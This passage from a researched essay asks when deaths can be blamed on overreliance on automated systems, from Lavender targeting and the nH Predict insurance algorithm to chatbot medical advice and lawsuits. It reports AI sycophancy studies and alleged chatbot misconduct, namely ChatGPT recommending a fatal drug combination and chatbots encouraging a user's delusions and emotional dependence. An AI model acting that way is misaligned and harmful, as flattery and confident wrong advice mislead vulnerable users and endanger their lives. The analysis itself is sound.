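The evidence on Lavender belongs in the same grade as other journalism based on unnamed sources. The officers who described the program claim first-hand knowledge, and the 2023 lecture supports part of their account, but no published official inquiry has tested it. According to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems. The officers attribute thousands of deaths to the program. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks of the war, but outsiders cannot tell how many came from strikes on people Lavender had marked.

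The officers also disagree about timing. The investigation says the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, but one officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. If E. is right, that bombing was ending when the approval came, so much of it happened before the army relaxed the checks. Another officer said it took a few weeks for everyone Lavender had marked to enter the tracking systems.

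### nH Predict

American insurers, whose reviewers are under no threat of attack, have used software to decide how long to pay for care. One program, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others in a database to estimate how many days of care she will need after leaving hospital. It comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest provider of private Medicare plans for older Americans.

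Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation until, according to his family's lawsuit, the algorithm calculated that he needed no more. The family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate sued in November 2023, along with the estate of Dale Tetzloff, who had also died after the insurer stopped paying for his stroke rehabilitation.

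HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, reports, citing internal documents, that naviHealth's 2023 target required staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor thought.

If this is accurate, the review failed the fourth condition. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, an employee with 50 such patients could add a total of ten days. One patient who needed ten extra days would use up the whole allowance, and the employee could then extend another stay only by shortening someone else's. Even an employee who knew an estimate was wrong, and had the time to show it and the formal authority to change it, could have a strong reason to leave it alone.

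The complaint also alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% applies only to appealed denials, although many people have described it as the overall error rate. Out of 10,000 denials, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win. It is unknown how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. On these figures alone, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%.

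High reversal rates are also common elsewhere in private Medicare plans. Federal investigators found that insurers ultimately approved about 95% of the denied nursing-home stays that patients appealed, and 97% of those that naviHealth had processed. The small difference doesn't show that nH Predict made decisions worse. But since insurers reversed nearly all the appealed denials, the initial reviews of those cases were probably not very thorough.

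When the families sued, UnitedHealth called the suit meritless and said it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helps it tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and said it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The alleged 1% target conflicts with this account, because an estimate that staff must match or face discipline is more than a guide.

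In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim allowed the families to pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contractual promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it had designed the program to replace doctors. The company also had to provide information about the members of its AI review board and the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. Over the summer, the case moved towards a decision on whether the families could represent a larger class of patients. No court has yet ruled on whether the main allegations are true.

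Nobody has established that nH Predict caused either man's death. Lokken was 91 and received further care because his family paid for it, so a court would need medical evidence that the denial had shortened his life. The families may never produce such evidence, because they can win their contract claims by showing only that UnitedHealth broke its promises.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

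A common response to these cases is to require human oversight by law. Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that such requirements can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. His argument has four premises:

1. Governments permit the use of risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
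2. The condition protects the public only if that person can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. The evidence suggests that people are mostly unable to do this.
4. The requirement nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe, and allows agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility when it fails.

He concludes that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems that officials would otherwise have had to repair or reject.

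The first two premises are hard to dispute. Research on automation bias and on American judges who overrode an algorithm provides good support for the third. But a few of those judges did better than the algorithm, so the evidence supports "mostly unable" but not "unable".

There is also direct evidence that oversight can work. A technical fault caused a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to display some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that call screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The screeners had information of their own, including what the caller had told them. Unlike the officers who checked a man's voice, they met at least the second condition for real review.

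Defenders of oversight can therefore reply that Green's evidence counts only against nominal review, not real review. Gitau suggests keeping reviewers active through measures such as making disagreement easy and auditing patterns of error. Green could accept much of this reply. He proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show that its use is appropriate and that their form of oversight works, and then submit this justification for public approval. When that evidence is missing, though, Green would keep the system out of use, while someone more optimistic might introduce it and improve the reviews later.

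The fourth premise is the most original and the hardest to test, because it depends on what officials would have done without the rule. The Israeli army answers criticism of Lavender by saying that humans make the decisions, which is the kind of reassurance Green has in mind. UnitedHealth's defence is similar. This is a good answer if the reviews are real, but if they are nominal, it draws attention away from the software's error rate. Neither case shows that the organisation would have abandoned its software if it couldn't give this answer.

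### Whose overreliance it is

It makes little sense to say that a nominal reviewer relied too much on the system if she could neither find the error nor stop the action. If the result would have been the same with a more careful and better trained reviewer, the fault lies with the organisation that designed the review.

Such an organisation can overrely on software by giving it a task it cannot do reliably, and on human approval by counting on the person who signs to catch the errors. The second mistake resembles Boeing's assumption that pilots would correct a malfunction in a particular way. It can spread to managers and courts, who may treat the signature as independent evidence.

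This does not excuse every reviewer. One of the Israeli officers said that, on his own initiative, he had added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets came home, because the number of attacks had fallen. He later called it a serious decision. B. had orders to follow the system, but he also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If he could have refused, he shares responsibility with the army.

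By the officers' account, the army knew that its software was wrong about one in ten of the people it marked as targets. If a life is valued at $10 million, then under the earlier checking rule, a check that found only one in a hundred of those errors would be worth $10,000 per target, before counting anyone else in the house. One officer said that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target", and delay can lead to deaths if a militant escapes. But the officers in Gaza described targeting men who were at home at night, at a pace their own commanders had set, whereas a Patriot crew had a minute because a missile seemed to be coming towards them.

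If the army understood the error rate and used the software anyway, "overreliance" may be too mild a word. +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) calls the killing of civilians "premeditated, calculated, and intentional", and Reason describes AI as a tool that lets governments do what they already wanted to do. The army denies any such intention. If the killing was intentional, though, Lavender is a poor example of overreliance, because better reviews would have helped only if the army had wanted to spare the people its software marked by mistake.

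## Acting on a chatbot's advice

Someone who asks a chatbot at midnight whether her chest pain can wait until morning has to ask the right question, judge the answer and live with the result by herself. She has no organisation that could give her more time or a second opinion, as an insurance reviewer or an intelligence officer does. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% (about one in eight US adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

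### What makes the advice hard to judge

Most patients have no training in interpreting symptoms or comparing possible diagnoses. *What's the Difference?* (2026) points out that they therefore have little independent basis for checking a chatbot's recommendations. Seeing a doctor is a much better check than rereading the answer, but patients may have consulted the chatbot to avoid the cost and trouble of a visit.

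According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people tend to take an unqualified statement as a confident one, and language models can't yet express their uncertainty reliably. The models' answers also resemble expert writing, with citations and an orderly structure, and their follow-up questions and expressions of sympathy can make the models seem more competent. Training encourages some of this, because the people who rate answers for developers often prefer confident answers, even when those answers are wrong.

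Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether lay people notice bad answers. They had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site. Four physicians judged the answers, and 44% fell into the low-accuracy group. Across three experiments with 300 people, participants could not tell the model's answers from doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' and said they would be likely to follow them. Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but that would not make the remaining errors easier to spot.

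*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* describes experiments in which people said they would follow a chatbot's advice less readily than a physician's. This only seems to contradict the earlier finding, because people can distrust advice labelled as AI and still find the text convincing. Shekar and colleagues also found that participants trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them. But all these studies asked people what they would do, without tracking what they later did.

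### Agreement as a reason to rely

Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models' answers cleared them in 51% of cases on average.

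Agreement from an adviser who agrees with nearly everyone is weak evidence. Suppose a woman thinks her plan has a 60% chance of being safe. A candid friend would approve 90% of safe plans and 20% of unsafe ones, so the friend's approval should raise her estimate to about 87%. If a chatbot approves 95% of safe plans and 80% of unsafe ones, its approval should raise her estimate only to 64%. She overrelies on the chatbot if she has reason to know how readily it agrees but gives its approval the same weight as her friend's.

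Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, who either read about an interpersonal conflict or discussed one of their own with a model. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Everyone in the experiments received AI answers, so the results show the effect of a more agreeable model but don't compare using a chatbot with thinking alone.

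Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which included a group with no chatbot. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments or forecasting the stock market, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a model. The model gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial view than against it, but people who used it still ended up further from their initial leanings than those who did not. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. The chatbot's information apparently influenced people more than its flattery did. A version instructed to be more agreeable reduced this benefit, but it still did not push people towards more extreme choices than those made without a chatbot.

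The two teams may have found different effects because most people care less about a forecasting exercise than about a quarrel with a partner or a symptom they hope is harmless. The evidence that agreement makes people trust a model more is therefore mixed, though the effect is plausible for personal matters. The evidence that agreement generally worsens decisions is weak. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked the more agreeable version less, so there may be a limit to how much flattery users want.

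### The Oxford trial

A randomised trial led by the University of Oxford tested how using a chatbot affects what members of the public decide to do about symptoms. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that the researchers gave each of 1,298 people in Great Britain one of ten everyday scenarios. In one, a young man developed a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to identify the likely condition and choose a next step, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used a language model, while a control group used other sources, such as an online search or their own judgement.

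When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). The people with chatbots also made no better decisions than the control group.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three problems with using chatbots for medical advice. People often didn't know what information the model needed. Small changes in how they phrased a question could produce very different answers. The answers tended to mix good and bad advice, which participants struggled to tell apart.

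Overreliance explains only part of the trial's result, although the trial is often cited as a warning against trusting chatbots. A participant who followed the wrong part of a partly correct answer may have relied on the chatbot too much. One who ignored the correct part relied on it too little, and one who left out a symptom may have received a reasonable answer for the symptoms she did describe. Telling all three to be more sceptical would have helped only the first. The participants were also describing invented illnesses, and a person in real pain might describe her symptoms more fully or be too unwell to try.

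### How ChatGPT Health sorts emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature designed partly for triage, which means suggesting how urgently people should see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

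Of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (52%) advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. This widely quoted figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The researchers ran a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, with very different results.

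| Emergency | Responses | Advised too little urgency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 | 88% |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 | 16% |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 | 0% |
| All six | 192 | 33 | 17% |

The 52% and 17% figures both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real life. The pattern of errors is more informative. ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies that were alarming from the start but did badly when the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In one asthma case, the response mentioned a test result showing that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it partly because he could still speak in full sentences. A lay reader would have seen both the warning sign and the reassurance, and would have had little basis for rejecting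 the reassurance.

ChatGPT Health also made the opposite error, advising a doctor's visit in 65% of responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home. In borderline cases, its recommended level of care changed 13% of the time when family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. But only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all recommendations after such reassurance stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

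A later replication suggests that the test's format affected the result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave one version of each original case to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original instructions, which required a single letter and banned clarifying questions, the models advised too little urgency in 8 of 48 emergency responses (17%), all for one version of the asthma case. The figure was 50% when the models answered patient-style messages in their own words, and 21% when the same messages asked for a single letter.

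Every free-text answer counted as an error had advised same-day care, which the scale grouped with waiting 24 to 48 hours. Many free-text answers also advised more urgent care depending on something the patient should check or report. Such answers are closer to how people normally use a chatbot, and probably safer than a single letter, but they leave part of the triage to a patient who may not know how to do it. Same-day care may also be too slow for an asthma attack that an inhaler has not relieved.

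The study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues shows that 52% is not a stable failure rate for current models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed ChatGPT Health, which they did not test. In another study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. The questions differed from those in the earlier tests, so these figures can't establish a trend, but they show that newer models still miss some serious cases.

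### What the chatbot does not know

A patient may open a chat with a few misspelt words and leave out important facts that written test cases usually include. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four cases that began this way. Nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, the patient reported vomiting and guessed that it was food poisoning. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, but none of the models asked about chronic illness or regular medication.

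The models usually recovered when the script supplied more information, and they corrected eight of the nine dangerous plans that the patient mentioned. A real patient might have read the advice about bland food and gone to bed without saying more. The researchers wrote the cases to expose this problem and ran each only once per model, so they can't say how common it is. All the models asked questions first when instructed to, which suggests that the problem is avoidable.

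Sometimes the user supplied the missing fact in an earlier conversation. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. They had another language model score the safety of each reply, first with only the recent messages and then with a profile based on the user's earlier conversations.

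About one in five conversations was rated high-risk on the first scoring, and the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points on the second. Scores for fitness advice changed most. An exercise plan or a fast that looks harmless for a healthy adult can be dangerous for someone who mentioned an ulcer or an eating disorder months earlier. About a quarter of the conversations that first seemed safe were unsafe for the person asking. Users might reasonably have assumed that ChatGPT would consider what they had already told it, much as some targeting staff reportedly assumed that Maven checked how old its intelligence was.

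A language model assigned these risk ratings, and nobody established how many users followed the advice or came to harm. The typical conversation scored six out of seven for safety. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also report that the share of conversations rated high-risk rose with each generation of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. This may partly reflect how people used the models. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, so longer or more serious conversations with the newer models would have raised the share even if the individual replies were no worse.

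### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, almost a year later. According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), they say he was using ChatGPT for guidance on combining drugs. They allege that it encouraged him to take Xanax, a prescription sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. They say the combination of Xanax, kratom and alcohol killed him.

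Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that Nelson started using ChatGPT at school in 2023 for homework and computer problems, and that it at first refused to answer his questions about drugs. Fox News carried his mother's earlier account, in which he asked how much kratom he would need for a strong high and ChatGPT replied that it could not give guidance on substance use. The family says its responses later changed. According to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the chatbot "actively recommended" the combination on the day of the overdose.

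The family blames the product's design, claiming that OpenAI deliberately removed safety measures to keep people using the chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). They are seeking damages and, according to Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death*, a pause to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched seven months after Nelson died. When SFGate first reported the death in January 2026, OpenAI called it heartbreaking and said it designs its models to refuse or safely handle requests for harmful content and to encourage users to seek support.

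The press accounts of the lawsuit all draw on the same complaint, so their agreement does not confirm it. A coroner's toxicology report can establish which substances were in Nelson's body and whether they killed him, but not why he took them. The complete chat history would show what he asked, what ChatGPT replied and whether he had mentioned drinking. Neither record would show for certain what he would have done without the chatbot.

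If the family's account is accurate, this is a strong example of overreliance on advice, because Nelson asked ChatGPT a question about safety, got a wrong answer that sounded confident, and acted on it. OpenAI could argue that he intended to take drugs anyway and that the earlier refusals had warned him not to use ChatGPT for this. The first point matters for causation, but someone determined to take a drug can still depend on advice about what not to combine it with. The second is weaker, because when a chatbot starts answering questions it used to refuse, a teenager could easily conclude that it can now answer them safely.

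It is also unclear how well Nelson could have recognised the danger. Warnings about mixing sedatives, opioids and alcohol are easy to find, and a pharmacist could have told him, but a person who is already intoxicated and nauseous would struggle to compare sources. Even if he relied too much on ChatGPT, OpenAI could still be at fault, as Tesla was in *Benavides v. Tesla* although the driver bore more of the blame.

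### The suicide lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, drawn him away from people who could have helped, and given him harmful responses when he was in crisis. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had ruled on the dispute by the end of 2025.

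An earlier group of cases concerns Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that he had formed an intense emotional attachment to one of the characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the service was a defective product. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with the company and Google, which they had also sued. Because the cases settled before trial, no jury decided whether the service had contributed to the deaths.

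Both boys' families mainly describe something closer to what Ibrahim and colleagues call emotional overdependence than to simply following bad advice. In emotional overdependence, a person becomes inappropriately attached to a chatbot for support or companionship, which may displace human relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this from relying on a model for a task. Whether emotional attachment also makes people more likely to follow a chatbot's practical advice is still an open question.

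*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) provides some evidence of how such attachment might begin. The study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with an agreeable chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap between the two preferences was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used a neutral chatbot. Feeling understood explained more than half of this difference, but greater certainty did not. The effect was small, and the study concerned advice on everyday matters, so it can't explain a suicide. It suggests that people may return to a chatbot because of how the conversation feels, even if they don't think its answers are more accurate.

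The legal claims depend much more on the products than on either description of the user. A family can try to prove that a company designed a chatbot badly, or failed to warn about its dangers, without showing that the child trusted it too much. This is also fairer to the child, since it makes little sense to hold a 14-year-old in distress to the standard of a trained driver or radiologist.

In a later test of such safeguards, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. A banner directing the user to a crisis line appeared for four of them and never for the other ten. Parents and users cannot know how far to rely on such an unpredictable safeguard. But ChatGPT Health did not exist when Raine and Setzer died, so the test is not evidence about the chatbots they used.

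### Two shootings as contrast cases

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Insurance Journal reports that a victim's family has also sued OpenAI, alleging that the gunman used ChatGPT to prepare the attack. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous year because of violent content. It considered telling the police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold.

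These deaths are not examples of overreliance, although they raise serious questions about what a chatbot should refuse to answer and when a company should warn the authorities. A person who uses a chatbot to pursue his own plan has not let it make his decision. The harm also does not depend on the chatbot being wrong. Accurate information could help an attacker more than false information, and checking every answer carefully might make his attack deadlier. By contrast, Nelson might have lived if he had checked ChatGPT's alleged advice with a pharmacist.

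The word "misuse" can blur this difference. Parasuraman and Riley used it to mean relying on automation too much, whereas people who discuss the shootings usually mean using a tool to do wrong. The remedies also differ. Making users more sceptical can help those at risk of following bad advice, but it does nothing to protect the victims of someone who already intends to kill.

The Tumbler Ridge case also does not show that OpenAI relied too much on its own software. OpenAI says its systems detected the account and its staff considered what to do. If their decision was wrong, the fault lay in the threshold or in how staff applied it, not in unquestioning acceptance of what the software found.

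A killing in Connecticut is harder to classify. Fox News reports on a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his paranoid delusions. If the chatbot only repeated beliefs he would have acted on anyway, the case resembles the shootings. If its agreement persuaded him that the delusions were true, he relied on it for a judgement about reality that it had no means of making. Even then, if his illness prevented him from doubting its answers, he could not fairly be expected to notice its limits, and the product would deserve more criticism for agreeing with him than he would for relying on it.

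## When a death can be attributed to overreliance

In the Connecticut case, nobody has established exactly what ChatGPT told the man, how much it influenced him or whether he would have killed his mother anyway. Any claim that someone died from overreliance raises similar questions, and the evidence may be strong on some of them and very weak on others.

### Four premises and the usual objections

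An attribution needs four premises:

1. Error: the system's output, or its silence, was wrong for the case.
2. Reliance: a person or an organisation acted on that output or silence.
3. Excess: they relied on the system more than its abilities, and what they could have known of them, justified.
4. Avoidability: without the excessive reliance, the victim would probably have lived.

All four have to be true, so an attribution can be unlikely even when each step in it is likely. If there is an 80% chance that the first is true, and an 80% chance that each of the others is true given that those before it are, the chance that all four are true is only 41%.

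The premise is only that the system was wrong in one case, which can be true of a product with no defect. Companies usually answer a claim of error by saying that the system worked as designed, and Ford can say this about BlueCruise, since investigators found no defect. But a car that keeps going towards a stationary vehicle is still wrong in that case. The defence is more persuasive for risk scores, because if 5% of the women with a score of 5% are attacked again, each attack is consistent with the score. For this purpose, a score is wrong about a particular woman if facts that officials had, or could easily have obtained, would have raised it enough to change their decision.

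A common objection to a claim of reliance is that the person would have made the same decision without the system. A record of what the person thought before seeing the output would help to answer this objection, as would evidence that they skipped a check because they believed the system had already done it.

A claim that someone relied too much on a system can be criticised as hindsight, or on the grounds that people should follow a system that is better than they are. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes*, a 2019 paper on measuring causal responsibility, analyses a control-room operator whose alert system is far more accurate than she is. She gets the best expected results by always doing what it indicates. The paper concludes that she then adds nothing of her own and has no causal responsibility for the outcome. This is a good defence of the operator, but not of an organisation that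 counted her as a safeguard.

A death can have several necessary causes. The Honda's driver in San Antonio would probably have lived if he had not stopped in the lane or if the Ford driver had been watching the road. Defendants dispute avoidability by arguing that something else caused the death. That other cause rules out attributing the death to overreliance only if it would probably have killed the victim even without the excessive reliance. The comparison should be with sensible use of the same system, which in San Antonio means an attentive driver with BlueCruise on.

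### The cases compared

The table applies the four premises to the main fatal cases. "Reported" means a premise rests on anonymous sources, and "alleged" means it rests on a plaintiff's claim.

| Case | Error | Reliance | Excess | Avoidability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Mountain View, Delray Beach (Tesla) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Official findings |
| Key Largo (Tesla) | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably | Jury verdict, appealed |
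| San Antonio (Ford) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Official finding |
| Philadelphia (Ford) | Yes | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Official finding |
| Tempe (Uber) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Official finding |
| Asiana 214 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Probably | Official finding |
| Boeing 737 MAX, two crashes | Yes | Boeing, not the crews | Boeing, arguably | Probably | Official findings |
| Tornado (Patriot) | Yes | Yes | Army yes, crew doubtful | Probably | Official findings |
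| F/A-18 (Patriot) | Yes | Army yes, officer unclear | Army yes, officer unclear | Probably | Classified inquiry, partly described in public |
| Iran Air 655 (Aegis) | Disputed | Probably not | No | Not applicable | Accounts of the official inquiry conflict |
| Lobna Hemid (VioGén) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Press, from records and relatives |
| Stefany González Escarraman (VioGén) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Press, and a verdict against the state |
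| Girl in Mie | Unclear | No | No | Not applicable | Official finding |
| Minab (Maven) | Reported | Reported | Command probably, staff unclear | Unclear | Officials' accounts of an unpublished inquiry |
| Gaza (Lavender) | Reported | Reported | Reported | Unclear | Journalism from unnamed sources |
| Gene Lokken, Dale Tetzloff (nH Predict) | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Unclear | Lawsuit |
| Sam Nelson (ChatGPT) | Alleged | Alleged | Unclear | Unclear | Lawsuit |
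| Adam Raine, Sewell Setzer III (chatbots) | Alleged | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Lawsuits, one settled |

Avoidability is the weakest premise in most of these cases, but it is weaker in some than in others. In San Antonio, Tempe and the three Tesla crashes that the NTSB investigated, it requires only that an attentive person would have reacted in time. In Philadelphia, the driver's drinking and speed might have been enough to cause the crash. Hemid's husband ignored a restraining order, so a higher grade might not have saved her. González Escarraman's husband might have ignored a restraining order too. Hurried reviewers might have approved the Minab strike even if they had known what Maven did not check. Nobody has shown that losing coverage shortened the lives of the two men in the nH Predict case.

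Nobody has publicly shown that all four premises hold for a particular death linked to Lavender. Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that the analysts did not show automation bias if they had no reasonable time to verify a target, and call the resulting killings wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. That classification puts the responsibility on whoever set the pace.

The premise that reliance was excessive is the weakest one in the case of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the crew had so little evidence against the classification. It is also the hardest one to establish in Nelson's case, because it depends on what a 19-year-old who may already have been intoxicated could have recognised.

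The main difficulty in the Key Largo case is showing reliance, because the driver might have reached for his phone in any car. Reliance is also hard to show for the officer in the F/A-18 case, who misunderstood his own order, and for the two boys, whose families describe attachment more than obedience to advice. There was no reliance in the Mie case. The 737 MAX crews resisted the software, and Boeing's mistake was partly that it relied on pilots. Error by the system is hard to show for Iran Air 655, where the display may have been right, and for Asiana 214, where the pilot had turned off the function he was counting on.

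The best-supported attributions are mostly road crashes, but this doesn't show that overreliance kills more people on roads than elsewhere, because evidence about other deaths is less often public. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its evidence, whereas armies classify theirs and many lawsuits settle before trial.

### Misplaced blame

Blaming AI can shield an organisation, because people may then not ask who bought the software, who maintained its data or who decided that nobody needed to check its output. This is why Crootof wants the Pentagon, not AI, to take the blame for Minab.

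A vendor can likewise defend itself by saying that the customer approved the decision, even if its product or training led the customer to expect checks that never happened. Crootof notes that American military contractors are also indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. After the same death, a military can blame the software while the software's maker blames the military's data, and each may be partly right.

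Blaming the AI can also cost the victim money. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in written cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a weight-loss plan. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself, and 36% of them gave the AI some of the fault.

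The researchers then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Participants did not always move all of the AI's share to the company. In 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, they moved some of that share to the victim or the user.

Even a small shift in fault can change how much a victim recovers. Suppose a woman has lost $100,000 and a juror moves five percentage points of fault from the AI to her. Comparative negligence reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, so she can recover $95,000. Contributory negligence bars compensation for a victim who is at fault at all, so she recovers nothing. The participants judged short descriptions online, without the evidence or deliberation of a real trial, and the range is wide, so the size of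 the effect is uncertain.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people can protect a complex system's reputation in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the moral and legal blame, even though she had limited control over the system.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and a tank that the operators used as a guide stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically.

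Early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission later identified systemic problems, but it also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor. By the definitions used for the fatal cases, the operators both relied on a misleading reading and overrode automation that was working correctly. Blaming them for both errors leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored persistent trouble with the filters.

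The Tempe crash partly fits Elish's idea. The operator was convicted, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, a 2023 paper on the different senses of responsibility, offers two reasons why this might happen. The nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, and the operator's failure to intervene is the cause that observers notice most easily. But the Tempe operator had more control than the idea implies, because she could have watched the road instead of a video. The NTSB also criticised Uber and Arizona, so she did not take all the blame.

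*Benavides v. Tesla* fits less well. The jury blamed the driver more than Tesla but still ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages, so having a person behind the wheel did not protect the company from liability.

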